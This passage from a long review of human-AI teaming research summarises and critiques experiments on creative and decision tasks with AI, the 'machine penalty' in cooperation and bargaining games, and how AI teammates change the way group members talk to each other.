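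*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) included the condition that the advertising experiment lacked. In this study, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, spent a working day on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

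Despite the title, the AI was a tool rather than a team member. Individuals and pairs consulted a chat program based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which contributed only when asked. The experiment can therefore show whether one person with a good tool can do without a colleague, but not how people work with an AI colleague.

People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs without it. They also made up for some of the missing colleague's expertise. Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI, both groups' proposals were more balanced. People who used AI also reported more positive emotions than those who worked alone without it, whereas the mood in the Mario teams was quite different.

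The researchers examined each stage of the work separately and found that AI mainly improved the ideas people came up with. It helped much less with choosing among them, which leaves a role for human judgement, at least with the models of that time.

The two experiments with Dell'Acqua as lead author had opposite results on performance, but they also differed in almost everything else. The Mario teams had to adjust to a player whose movements they could not control. At Procter & Gamble, people could read the AI's answer, think about it and ignore it, and nobody lost a colleague halfway through the task.

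### When members know different things

One of the main advantages of a team is that its members know different things. Psychologists study this with a hidden-profile task, in which no member has enough information to find the best option alone. For example, three people have to choose between two sites for a shop. Site A has two advantages, and everyone knows both. Site B has three, but each person knows only a different one of them. Each person therefore sees two advantages for A and one for B, and prefers A, although B is better. Groups often fail at such tasks because they talk mostly about what they all already know.

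Zercher and colleagues gave a task of this kind to 215 people in 81 teams. Some teams had only human members, and the others also had a member based on ChatGPT. In one version, the AI had all the information, and in the other, the information was spread unevenly across the people and the AI.

Teams with an AI teammate made more accurate decisions than all-human teams when the AI had all the information, but not when it had only part of it. This limit is important because an AI that knows everything removes the difficulty the task is meant to create. In the shop example, it could list all five advantages. Real teams rarely have such a member, and a team that did might not need the others for that decision.

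The researchers also studied videos of the discussions, chats with the AI and survey answers. Successful teams trusted the AI and used what it told them, while teams whose AI had partial information were more mistrustful and critical. The researchers varied what the AI knew but not how far people trusted it, so mistrust may have kept teams from using good information, or it may have been a sensible reaction to an AI that knew less. The journal received the paper in December 2023, so the AI was probably an early version of ChatGPT. A newer model might be better at asking people for the missing facts.

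An AI that repeats what people know can even do harm. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes MIT research on individuals, such as radiologists, who have an AI adviser. If people don't notice that the advice repeats what they already know, their decisions can get worse, presumably because they count the same evidence twice. In a hidden-profile task, this double counting would strengthen the group's preference for the wrong option, but the MIT research did not test groups.

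### Taking turns at a word puzzle

In one kind of group, members act one after another, without discussion. In the word game from *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, mentioned earlier, each player made ten guesses and passed only the best one so far to the next player. The game ended after ten rounds.

Each condition had 50 games. In the mixed games, people played 259 rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from June 2025, played 241. Nobody told the participants that some guesses came from an AI, so an AI label could not have influenced them.

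The lead of the mixed groups, reported earlier, is in the best score per round, averaged over all rounds. By that measure they also beat people who played all ten rounds alone. This table shows the best guess in the whole game instead:

| Who played | Average best guess in a game | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI | 119.8 | 102.1 to 137.4 |
| One person, all ten rounds | 113.8 | 96.8 to 130.9 |
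| Different people | 113.2 | 96.4 to 129.9 |
| AI only | 94.8 | 79.0 to 110.6 |

The mixed groups still rank first, but their lead over all-human groups is small compared with the width of the intervals. The evidence for their higher average per round is also weaker than it appears, because the statistical tests seem to treat all rounds as independent, although every round after the first starts with the best guess from earlier ones. The 500 rounds in each condition come from only 50 games, which used ten secret words, and some people played up to ten games.

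The mixed groups' advantage over all-AI groups is more convincing than their advantage over all-human groups. Agents scored significantly better in mixed groups than with other agents, while the improvement for people was not significant (p = 0.083). The all-AI groups tended to keep guessing words with similar meanings, such as musical instruments when the answer was "compass". A person's guess could lead the next agent away from those words.

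A second model did not replace this human contribution. Groups that combined Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 72.7 points per round, not significantly more than the 69.4 of Gemini alone. Groups of people and Gemini averaged 83.5. Newer models may be less likely to get stuck and would then gain less from human partners.

### Better than people, worse than the better part

The largest collections of evidence mainly cover one person working with one AI. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results, mostly from studies with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. In their 2026 analysis, which covers only generative AI, they found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two.

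Some combinations succeed despite the negative average. About 93 per cent of the variation among results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. In the 2024 analysis, combinations did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The word puzzle fits this pattern, since the all-AI groups had the lowest scores and the mixed groups the highest. So do the Mario teams, where the computer player was stronger than nearly everyone it joined.

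When the AI is much better than the person, the person can contribute only by knowing which of its answers to change, and changing a correct answer makes the team worse. This suggests that synergy could become rarer as AI improves, even while teams with AI get better results, because a newer model also raises the standard that the team has to beat.

The 2026 analysis also links better results to dividing the work, for example by giving people and AI different subtasks. This makes sense, because each member can then do what they are best at. Vaccaro and colleagues did not randomise how teams worked, though, and tasks that are easy to divide may also suit AI in other ways. The Overcooked pairs show that a clearer division of roles is not always enough.

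The analysis leaves out much of the evidence on AI members because it excludes studies that used simple programs or hidden human operators, studies that measured only experience, and work not published in a peer-reviewed outlet. AI agents screened the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

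### A chance to learn

People may also do badly with an AI because they have had no chance to learn when it is right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. Typically, participants completed 30 trials in one session without practice. They were given the correct answers in only ten of the studies.

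The researchers compared synergy in results with and without feedback, and looked separately at those in which the AI explained its answers:

| Results included | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The values are in standard deviations, and the brackets hold 95 per cent credible intervals, which probably contain the true values given the data and the model. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer persuasive, and people who never see the correct answer can't tell that it misled them. With feedback, they can learn which explanations to believe.

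The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) presents it as evidence that the earlier verdict was too pessimistic. That is a reasonable interpretation, but both estimates with feedback are compatible with zero or negative synergy, and the +0.30 estimate comes from only 24 results. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned half its participants to receive feedback, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or better-matched partners. Berger and colleagues found that other features of the studies did not change the direction of the effect, but they too call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

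Better evidence of learning comes from watching the same people over time. In three studies for which the researchers had data on individual trials, people learned to follow an AI that outperformed them only when they had useful information about its performance. An average over all trials can hide this improvement because it mixes early mistakes with later decisions. For example, the Mario teams had caught up by the sixth round, but their average over all six rounds was a clear loss.

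The Mario players could see at once when they bumped into someone, but people who write a report or choose a strategy with a language-model agent may wait months to find out whether its advice was good. They can ask the agent to explain itself, but Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, points out that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and are not independent feedback.

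## Do people cooperate and share equally with members presented as AI?

In many games played for real money, people cooperate less with partners they believe to be machines, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty. Most of the evidence comes from two-player games, and the penalty does not always appear in groups. People grouped with one supposed AI contributed about as much to a common pot as people who thought all their partners were human. But when groups of three bargained over a sum of money, the players presented as AI earned about 18 per cent less than the others.

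### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People may cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to cheat them, or because they are happy to cheat it. The trust game separates these motives. The first player either ends the game, which gives both players 30 points, or lets the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first. By then the first player has already cooperated, so fear of being cheated can't explain a selfish choice.

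Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play either this game or a prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with 604 Americans from the team's 2021 study. Each participant played once, with a person or with an AI that the researchers had set to cooperate as often as people did in the same role. These are the shares who cooperated:

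| Decision | Country | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | United States | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, first player | Japan | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |

Americans trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person, and 83 per cent of the second players predicted that it would cooperate. Two thirds of them then took the 100 points and left it with nothing, while only a quarter did this to a person. They felt little guilt about exploiting the AI, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not think they can hurt a machine. A person left with nothing has also lost real money, which an AI could not have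 spent.

The paper describes this kind of exploitation as absent in Japan, which slightly overstates the evidence. Japanese second players also cooperated 10 percentage points less with the AI, and the sample was too small to tell whether that gap was due to chance. The gap was smaller in Japan than in the United States (p = 0.008 for both games combined), but the data can't show why, because the two countries differ in many ways. The Japanese sessions took place in the summer of 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, so the figures may have changed.

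### When every partner is a machine

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, looked for the penalty in groups of four. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of the public goods game described at the start. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines, meaning "computer programs that make decisions", and told others the truth. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the shared pot by 1.6.

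In some versions, players could also react to each other after every round. A reward cost the giver 4 tokens and added 12 to another player's earnings, while a punishment cost 4 and took 12 away. The table shows how much less people contributed when they thought their partners were machines:

| What players could see or do | Penalty in tokens (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
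| See what each player contributed | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions, and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, both with partners presented as humans and with partners presented as machines, so the gap between the two remained. It disappeared only when players could both reward and punish.

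The likely reason is how people reacted to rewards. With rewards alone, people who received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less the next time, as if testing how little they could get away with. They stopped doing this when punishment was possible, even though players used only about 4 per cent of their chances to punish supposed machines. Makovi and colleagues found this pattern after looking at the data and call their explanation exploratory.

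The gap may also have closed partly because people cooperated less with supposed human partners, which would be an undesirable way to close it. Having both tools rather than only one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people with supposed machine partners, but lowered them by 1.0 among people with supposed human partners. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.17), but if it is real, it accounts for more than a third of the reduction in the gap.

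All these groups were an extreme case, because participants believed they were the only human present. The researchers also ran some groups in which they described only one or two of the three partners as machines and showed players only the totals. Contributions in these groups were no different from those in groups with supposedly human partners. This comparison was also exploratory, but the groups were more like a typical mixed group, in which an AI joins several people.

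### One AI among three people

Mutzner and colleagues tested the typical case in a public goods experiment with three people and one bot in each group. They expected the AI label to reduce cooperation because it had done so in two-player games.

The label made no detectable difference, and the equivalence test described earlier excluded an effect of more than 5 tokens out of 100. It also did not predict whether people cooperated in the single prisoner's dilemma that followed.

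This evidence has the weaknesses already described, including an unregistered test and few groups per condition, but these weaknesses are too small to hide a penalty like the one Makovi and colleagues measured when all the partners were presented as machines. That penalty was 2.4 to 4.0 tokens out of 20, equivalent to 12 to 20 tokens out of 100, which is far outside the range that fits the data here.

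A small penalty for the AI label remains possible. Excluding participants who doubted what they had been told about their group raised the estimated advantage of the human label in the main regression from 1.1 to 3.1 tokens. Disbelief may have diluted a real effect, but the estimate could also be mostly noise (p = 0.40).

The bot's behaviour made no clear difference either. After accounting for earlier contributions, people contributed about as much in groups where the bot never contributed as in groups where it always contributed everything. Mutzner and colleagues think this is because players saw only totals, so they could not blame the AI in particular.

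Hidden contributions can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw only totals still contributed less when all their partners were presented as machines. Who loses from a selfish choice may also matter. In the game with a multiplier of 1.5, a player who withholds one token deprives each of the other three members of 0.375 tokens. If one of the three is an AI, the player can't reduce its earnings without also taking money from two people. If all three are machines, no other person loses money.

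### Dividing 12 points

In a bargaining game, by contrast, a player can offer less to one member without taking anything from another. Godazgar and colleagues used such a game with 2,234 people in 776 groups of three. In rounds of up to two minutes, players proposed ways to divide 12 points by selecting cells on a grid, and could not send messages. Any two players could agree on a division by staying on the same cell for ten seconds. The third player could join them there, but otherwise received nothing, even if the agreed division left them some points.

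All the players were human, including those labelled as AI. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and its value fell steadily to zero, so haggling cost everyone money. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and one randomly drawn round determined each player's bonus.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round and those labelled human earned £0.879. The group's total, calculated here from the average earnings, hardly depended on the labels:

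| Labels in the group | Each "human" earned | Each "AI" earned | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human | £0.81 | – | £2.42 |
| Two human, one AI | £0.88 | £0.66 | £2.42 |
| One human, two AI | £0.87 | £0.76 | £2.39 |
| Three AI | – | £0.77 | £2.30 |

So the label mainly moved money from one player to another. People labelled human earned more in a group with an AI than in an all-human group, and a single AI grouped with two humans earned the least.

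Players favoured opponents labelled human from their opening offers. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the AI. Players labelled AI did much the same, offering 3.23 and 2.58. They didn't know they were labelled AI, so they had no reason to side with the other "AI". Older players favoured humans less. On average, players under 30 offered humans 0.86 points more than AI, while those aged 50 or over offered humans 0.47 points more.

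### Left out, or given less?

A player can lose out in this game by being left out of the deal or by getting a smaller share of it. Players labelled AI were part of the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for those labelled human. When they were included, they earned £0.873 on average, compared with £0.996. The researchers split the gap between the two causes like this:

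gap = difference in inclusion × average payoff + difference in payoff × average inclusion

= 0.047 × £0.935 + 0.123 × 0.859

= £0.044 + £0.106 = £0.150

Exclusion therefore accounts for 29 per cent of the gap and worse terms for 71 per cent. Checking only whether the "AI" players took part in decisions would miss most of their disadvantage. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with the same kind of bargaining, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues found that women earned less than men mostly because others left them out.

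The split describes the data but does not show what would happen if one cause were removed. A player who accepts a poor share is easier to include, so if the "AI" players had insisted on equal shares, others might have excluded them more often.

Members presented as AI earned less even when all three players agreed, which happened in about 58 per cent of all agreements. In the mixed groups, players labelled human earned £0.117 more per round from these deals than those labelled AI. Unanimity is weak evidence of fairness in this game because once two players have settled on a cell, the third has ten seconds to accept it or get nothing. The last player to join received 2.6 points fewer than the first.

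However, "AI" players were no more likely than others to join last, and they received about 0.55 points less than "human" players who joined at the same stage, so joining late cannot explain the gap.

Players did not clearly profit from choosing an AI partner. In deals between two players, people who had faced one opponent of each kind kept 5.37 points with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Still, players labelled human made 63 per cent of their two-player deals with the other human. The researchers saw only the deals that players reached, so they can't say what a player would have earned with the other partner.

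The overall gap in offers did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same people. The players presented as AI were people and behaved that way, but their opponents kept offering them less.

### Does it help if the AI represents a person?

If people shortchange an AI because nobody is hurt, they should be more generous when it plays on a person's behalf. Godazgar and colleagues tested this by telling half the groups that they might include AI agents trained on human play, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent.

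The gap was £0.160 per round when the AI members were described as independent agents and £0.148 when they were described as delegates. The delegate description did not clearly reduce the gap, but the experiment does not prove that the description is irrelevant. The equivalence test narrowly failed (p = 0.051) with the limit the researchers used in their main analysis, though it would have succeeded with a limit set differently. Players also saw the plain label "AI" during the game whichever description they had read, so they may have given little thought to the person behind a delegate.

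Earlier studies conflict on whether people treat an AI better when it represents a human. Godazgar and colleagues cite bargaining studies in which people did so when they understood that a human would receive the AI's earnings, and others in which people also penalised the person it represented. If their own result holds when an AI represents a real person, that person may get a worse deal in a group negotiation just because the others know it is an AI.

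### Why the label matters in one game and not in the other

The two group experiments do not contradict each other, because they gave people very different opportunities to treat an AI member worse:

| | One supposed AI and a shared pot (Mutzner and colleagues) | Bargaining over 12 points (Godazgar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Can players see what each member does? | No, only the total | Yes |
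| Can they leave the AI out? | No | Yes |
| Can they give the AI less than the others? | No, everyone gets an equal share | Yes |
| Effect of the AI label | None detected | About 18% lower earnings |

On this account, people in both experiments may have cared less about the AI's earnings than about a person's, but only the bargainers could lower the AI's earnings without also lowering another person's. This would also explain why the penalty reappeared in the public goods game when all three partners were presented as machines.

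Nobody has yet tested this explanation in a single experiment, and the two experiments also differed in other ways. The bargainers all came from a panel in the United States, where people exploited AI so much in the trust game. Only 35 of the 236 people in the public goods experiment were American, while 84 were South African and 46 British. Nationality could account for part of the difference. In addition, the member presented as AI was actually a bot in one experiment and a person in the other.

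The larger sample in the bargaining study is a less likely explanation. The label effect there was 0.44 standard deviations, which would be around 9 tokens in the public goods game. The smaller experiment should have detected an effect of that size.

A direct test would keep the game, the country and the label the same and change one thing that players can see or do at a time. Some groups in a public goods game could see each member's contribution, others could also decide how to divide the pot, and others could drop a member, much as people cut ties in the network experiments. Seeing contributions may not be enough to reduce the penalty. It stayed about the same when Makovi and colleagues revealed them, although their players had no human partners to compare with the machines.

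### When others may ask an AI for advice

People may also change their behaviour when every group member is human but some might be consulting an AI. Such a group is not mixed in the sense used here, because the AI is a tool, but the situation is now common. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied this situation in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool.

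One experiment compared two conditions in which participants were not allowed to use AI. In one, participants learned that the ban also applied to the other three members of their group. In the other, they learned that it did not apply to everyone, so some members might be getting help from an AI. Participants then made decisions in two games.

The public goods game gave each player 20 tokens, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 coins to each member. In the weakest-link game, players divided 20 hours between a private project, which paid one coin per hour, and a group project, whose success depended on the least committed member:

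earnings = 20 − own hours + 1.6 × the lowest number of hours anyone gave

If all four give 20 hours, each earns 32 coins. If one gives nothing, those who gave everything earn nothing. A player who keeps all 20 hours always earns 20 coins. If the others each give either everything or nothing, giving everything earns more on average only when the chance that all three do so is above 20/32, or 62.5 per cent. If they decide independently, each must be about 86 per cent likely to give everything, so a small doubt about each player is enough to make caution sensible.

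Atella-Suri and Kube expected the two games to go in opposite directions. They thought that people would see AI-assisted players as more calculating, which is bad for a common pot but might help a group recognise that full effort pays best. Instead, both figures fell:

| Average decision | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed to the pot | 9.53 | 7.39 | −22% |
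| Hours given to the group project | 12.62 | 10.40 | −18% |

Participants also felt less close to members who might use AI, rating their closeness at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.2 when nobody could use it. In the public goods game, they thought others would consider a smaller contribution acceptable (6.6 tokens, compared with 8.6). In the weakest-link game, they expected the others to put in about two hours less.

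The share of people who gave more when others gave more was about the same whether others might use AI (80 per cent) or not (73 per cent). But these conditional cooperators responded less strongly when others might use AI, adding about 0.80 tokens for each extra token the others gave on average, compared with about 0.94 when nobody could use AI.

Uncertainty about what an AI would advise may have contributed. The researchers gave two chatbots the same decisions, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing to the pot in 95 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything in 54 and nothing in 43. For the group project, ChatGPT recommended zero hours in 81 runs and Gemini recommended the full 20 in 95. A participant who knew that a teammate had asked "an AI" would therefore have learned very little about what that teammate would do.

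Each person decided once, before learning what the others had done, so these participants count as independent observations. The effects are still imprecise. A rough 95 per cent interval for the drop in contributions, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from just below zero to 4.4 tokens. The p-value for contributions, 0.042, is from a one-sided test, which is less strict than a two-sided one.

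The participants may also have resented the unequal rules more than they resented the AI. They had to decide unaided while others may have had help, and they might have held back in the same way if the others had been allowed a calculator or a friend's advice. In a third condition, people who were allowed to use AI themselves also contributed little (7.1 tokens) and gave few hours (10.8). Resentment at a ban cannot explain this, but these people may have followed a chatbot's advice.

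Two related studies summarised by Atella-Suri and Kube suggest that merely suspecting AI involvement has a weaker effect. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had a language model make one partner's decisions in several two-player games. Cooperation, trust and fairness declined when participants knew this, but not when they were unsure whether they were playing with a person or an AI. Shen and colleagues (2025) gave one of two players a chatbot to consult and found no significant change in overall cooperation, although players without a chatbot saw their assisted partners as more competitive and less warm.

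### Choosing an AI as a partner

All the penalties described so far come from people who were assigned an AI, or a supposed AI. Letting people choose their partners can reveal preferences that their decisions within a game may not. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), which compared AI agents with each other, points out that two agents can bring a team the same score while people strongly prefer to play with one of them. It proposes that people look for warmth in agents as well as competence. When the choice of partner affects what participants earn, they also have less reason to give the answer they think the researcher wants.

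When people can choose between human and AI partners, the label may matter most at the beginning. Godazgar and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, in which disclosing that a partner was an AI affected whom people selected, and this effect changed as they gained experience. The title indicates that people came to prefer trustworthy AI partners. A label can put people off, but it also lets them learn which kind of partner behaves well.

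However, the AI has to behave in a way that people value, and being as generous as possible may not be the best approach. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that selfish and altruistic agents did not overcome the penalty. This fits the American results in the trust game, where the AI's cooperation mostly gave people a chance to exploit it.

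Experience may have failed to help the players labelled "AI" in the bargaining game because they were people who bargained like everybody else. Their opponents therefore could not learn that an AI could be the better partner. It is unclear whether a real AI agent that made fair offers and rejected unfair ones would have earned an equal share by the tenth round.

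## How does an AI member change the way people talk to one another?

An AI member that writes a lot seems to make people less responsive to each other, while one that speaks briefly and admits mistakes can get them to talk more. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked together for less than half an hour, and several studies compare teams with different numbers of people.

### Does the AI crowd people out?

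*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), from the research group behind Alex Ivy, compares 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat for 18 minutes and received new information partway through. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, and had the same persona in all 16 teams.

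The researchers scored the chats with Group Communication Analysis, described earlier. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) summarises the results. The AI wrote the most, repeated itself the most and added the least new information. Students with an AI teammate were less responsive to each other than students in all-human teams, and they reported less belonging and lower status in the group. The change in communication appeared early in the session.

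Students also felt less valued in teams where the AI wrote a larger share of the chat. This result is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how much the AI wrote. Two students who did not get on may have felt less valued for that reason and also written less to each other, which would have left the AI with a larger share of the chat.

Other studies have similar findings. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial presented in April 2026, students in all-human teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas than students with an AI collaborator. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that people in all-human teams communicated more often and for longer, whatever their role, and that the AI communicated most in the mixed teams.

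### Two people or three?

The main difficulty with the rescue study is that its mixed teams had two people and its all-human teams had three. Suppose every member writes 20 replies, ten to each teammate. In an all-human team, each person receives 20 replies from people. If an AI replaces one person, each remaining person receives ten replies from the other person and ten from the AI, so they get half as many replies from people even though nobody has become less responsive.

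Researchers can correct for this by counting replies per human partner, which gives ten in both teams. According to Graffius, the researchers used measures for each student, but the difference in group size remains. That difference could also affect belonging, because someone who doesn't get on with one teammate can turn to another person in the all-human team, but only to the AI in the mixed one.

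An earlier experiment from the same group shows how much the missing person can matter. Choi and colleagues gave teams 20 minutes to rank 15 items by their importance for survival after a crash. The number of messages per student comes from their results, and the team totals follow from it:

| | Two students and an AI | Three students |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per student | 17.2 | 21.5 |
| Messages from all the students in a team | 34.4 | 64.6 |

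The two students in a mixed team together wrote about 30 fewer messages than the three students in an all-human team. Roughly 22 of those are messages the third student would have written, and only about nine come from the two students each writing less. The drop per student could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The students with an AI teammate also scored no lower on responsiveness, averaging 0.092 compared with 0.08 in all-human teams (p = 0.19). This may not contradict the rescue study, because the score covers responses to any member, and some of the students' replies may have been to the AI rather than each other.

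Both studies make the right comparison for a teacher who is thinking of giving a student's place to an AI, because that decision removes a student as well as adding an AI. But researchers would need the same number of people in both kinds of team to find out whether the AI itself makes people talk less to each other. They could also ask a human member to write long, repetitive messages, to test whether a person who behaved like the AI would do the same harm.

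The rescue study also had a small, unusual sample of about 80 students from one university, with only three men in the mixed teams. Graffius argues that the results apply to one agent that talked a lot and added little, rather than to AI teammates in general. That seems right, although the agent in the survival task behaved much the same way.

### Talking to the machine

The AI in the survival task, which ran on GPT-4, wrote 40 per cent of the messages in a typical mixed team. Its messages were about three times as long as the students', so it produced roughly two thirds of the words. It proposed ways to sort the items, set priorities and repeatedly asked for agreement, and students often just approved its suggestions.

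Choi and colleagues call the AI "socially detached", a term for members who are very active but mostly pursue their own line of thought. When one student praised the team's work with the slang word "fire", the AI explained that fire cannot burn on the moon. But the AI's responsiveness score was as high as the students' (0.097, compared with 0.092). It followed the subject of the conversation well enough, but it missed the tone and repeated itself.

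Once students recognised the AI, often by its flat tone and long messages, they started treating it as a secretary. They asked it to go over the list again or put the items in order, and they checked their own judgements with it. Students in mixed teams also used more social language than students in all-human teams. The researchers interpret this as people taking over the social side of the work.

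The evidence for this interpretation is fairly weak. The statistical test appears to treat more than 2,600 pieces of text as independent, although they came from 216 speakers, including the AIs. Words such as "tell" and "thank" may also count as social language, but people use them when they give a secretary instructions, so a rise in such words doesn't show that the students were warmer to each other.

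People have less reason to be sociable with a machine. *Collaborating with AI Agents* points out that an AI partner does not need rapport, emotional support or help to repair a conflict. In a group, people might carry this businesslike style into their conversations with each other.

The students who worked with Alex Ivy apparently used one style with the agent and another with each other. Nixon and colleagues found less agreement, less social language and fewer exclamations in the students' replies to the agent than in their replies to each other. Every team included the agent, so it is unclear whether the students would have been even warmer to each other without it.

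### Does the agent's body matter?

An agent's appearance may also affect how people address it. Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues studied this in an escape room at the University of Pisa (*Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks*, 2026). Teams had 25 minutes to solve four puzzles. Twenty teams had three people, and 57 had two people and an agent based on ChatGPT-4.

The agent was a plain computer box, an animated face on a screen or Abel, a very realistic humanoid robot. It spoke in the same tone of voice each time and followed the same instructions. Abel did not use gestures or facial expressions, so the experiment mainly tests what the agent looks like. The last column multiplies the two before it:

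| Agent | Messages per person | Words per message | Words per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 3.3 | 10.5 | 35 |
| Animated face | 3.1 | 13.5 | 41 |
| Humanoid robot | 2.3 | 18.7 | 43 |

People spoke to the robot less often but at greater length, so the total number of words differed much less than the number of messages. They also used the imperative more often with the robot than with the box.

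Cominelli and colleagues see signs of more natural conversation with the robot and the animated face. They compared about 130 features of people's language, such as the share of proper nouns, and found that 11 to 19 differed between each pair of agents. With so many tests, chance alone would produce about six or seven differences per pair. Some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to know which.

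People in the all-human teams exchanged 7.6 messages each, more than twice as many as people exchanged with any of the agents. The figures for mixed teams cover only what people said to the agent, not what the two people said to each other, so they don't show that an agent made people talk less to one another.

The mixed teams made fewer errors than the all-human teams and solved the first puzzle faster. But 67 per cent of the mixed teams escaped in time, compared with 85 per cent of the all-human teams. That gap could be due to chance.

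### Supportive and contrarian agents

What an AI agent says and how it says it can affect a team even when nobody knows it is an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* with 905 people in groups of three. Some groups included one or two AIs, which the researchers did not disclose. Each group had ten minutes to discuss how to survive in the cold, whom a self-driving car should protect, or the plot of a film.

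Supportive agents encouraged people and looked for agreement, while contrarian agents questioned what the others said and raised objections. To make the agents seem human, the researchers had them write casually and make occasional mistakes. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50 per cent chance of posting a message. It could not post more than three in a row.

People could barely tell the disguised AI teammates from human ones. Afterwards, they identified an AI teammate as AI in 31 per cent of cases and mistook a human teammate for an AI in 28 per cent. The results therefore mostly reflect what the agents did rather than people's reactions to the label "AI".

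After the chat, people rated their psychological safety, the belief that they can take risks or raise problems in a team without suffering for it. Two raters who did not know which groups contained an AI scored the quality of the discussions. These are the differences from groups of three people, in standard deviations:

| Group | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two people and a supportive AI | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.59 |
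| Two people and a contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 |

The effects are large for a ten-minute chat, but they seem to come from only one of the three tasks, probably the film plot. The statistical model estimates a separate effect for each task, and the tests behind these figures are consistent with a sample of about 65 groups, not the full 572 in the study.

Neither measure isolates what happened between the two people. Someone who feels unable to take risks "on this team" may be thinking only of the contrarian AI member. The raters scored whole conversations, including the AI's messages, so a supportive agent's own good messages could raise the score.

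An unpleasant discussion can still be useful. In the survival task, people repeated the ranking alone after the discussion. Those who had talked with one other person and a contrarian AI improved about 0.85 standard deviations more than those from all-human groups. Having to defend a ranking against objections may have helped them. But people who had talked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those from all-human groups, so both groups may have learned about survival from the AIs.

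### Five weeks with the same agent

A ten-minute experiment cannot show whether people get used to an agent's manner. Nixon and colleagues followed 17 student teams through weekly sessions and analysed four of those sessions. In nine teams, the agent, Alex Ivy, challenged quick agreement. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged contributions that others had overlooked.

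After each session, students rated how well their team had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive agent rated themselves lower than teams with the challenging agent at first, but higher by the end (p = 0.015). Students in the teams with the supportive agent also used more positive words over time in their spoken reflections.

However, students rated the supportive agent as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Its encouragement may have taken several weeks to work, or the students may have grown closer by putting up with a teammate they found useless. The second explanation has some support, because the teams that rated the agent as least helpful improved the most (r = 0.64).

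Some of the improvement after the first week may be due to a better agent rather than to time. After the first session, the researchers loosened the restrictions on both versions of the agent and gave both a new system for deciding when to speak. They argue that this cannot bias the comparison, since they changed both versions at the same time. But the change could have helped the supportive agent more, because it had been contributing so little to the task.

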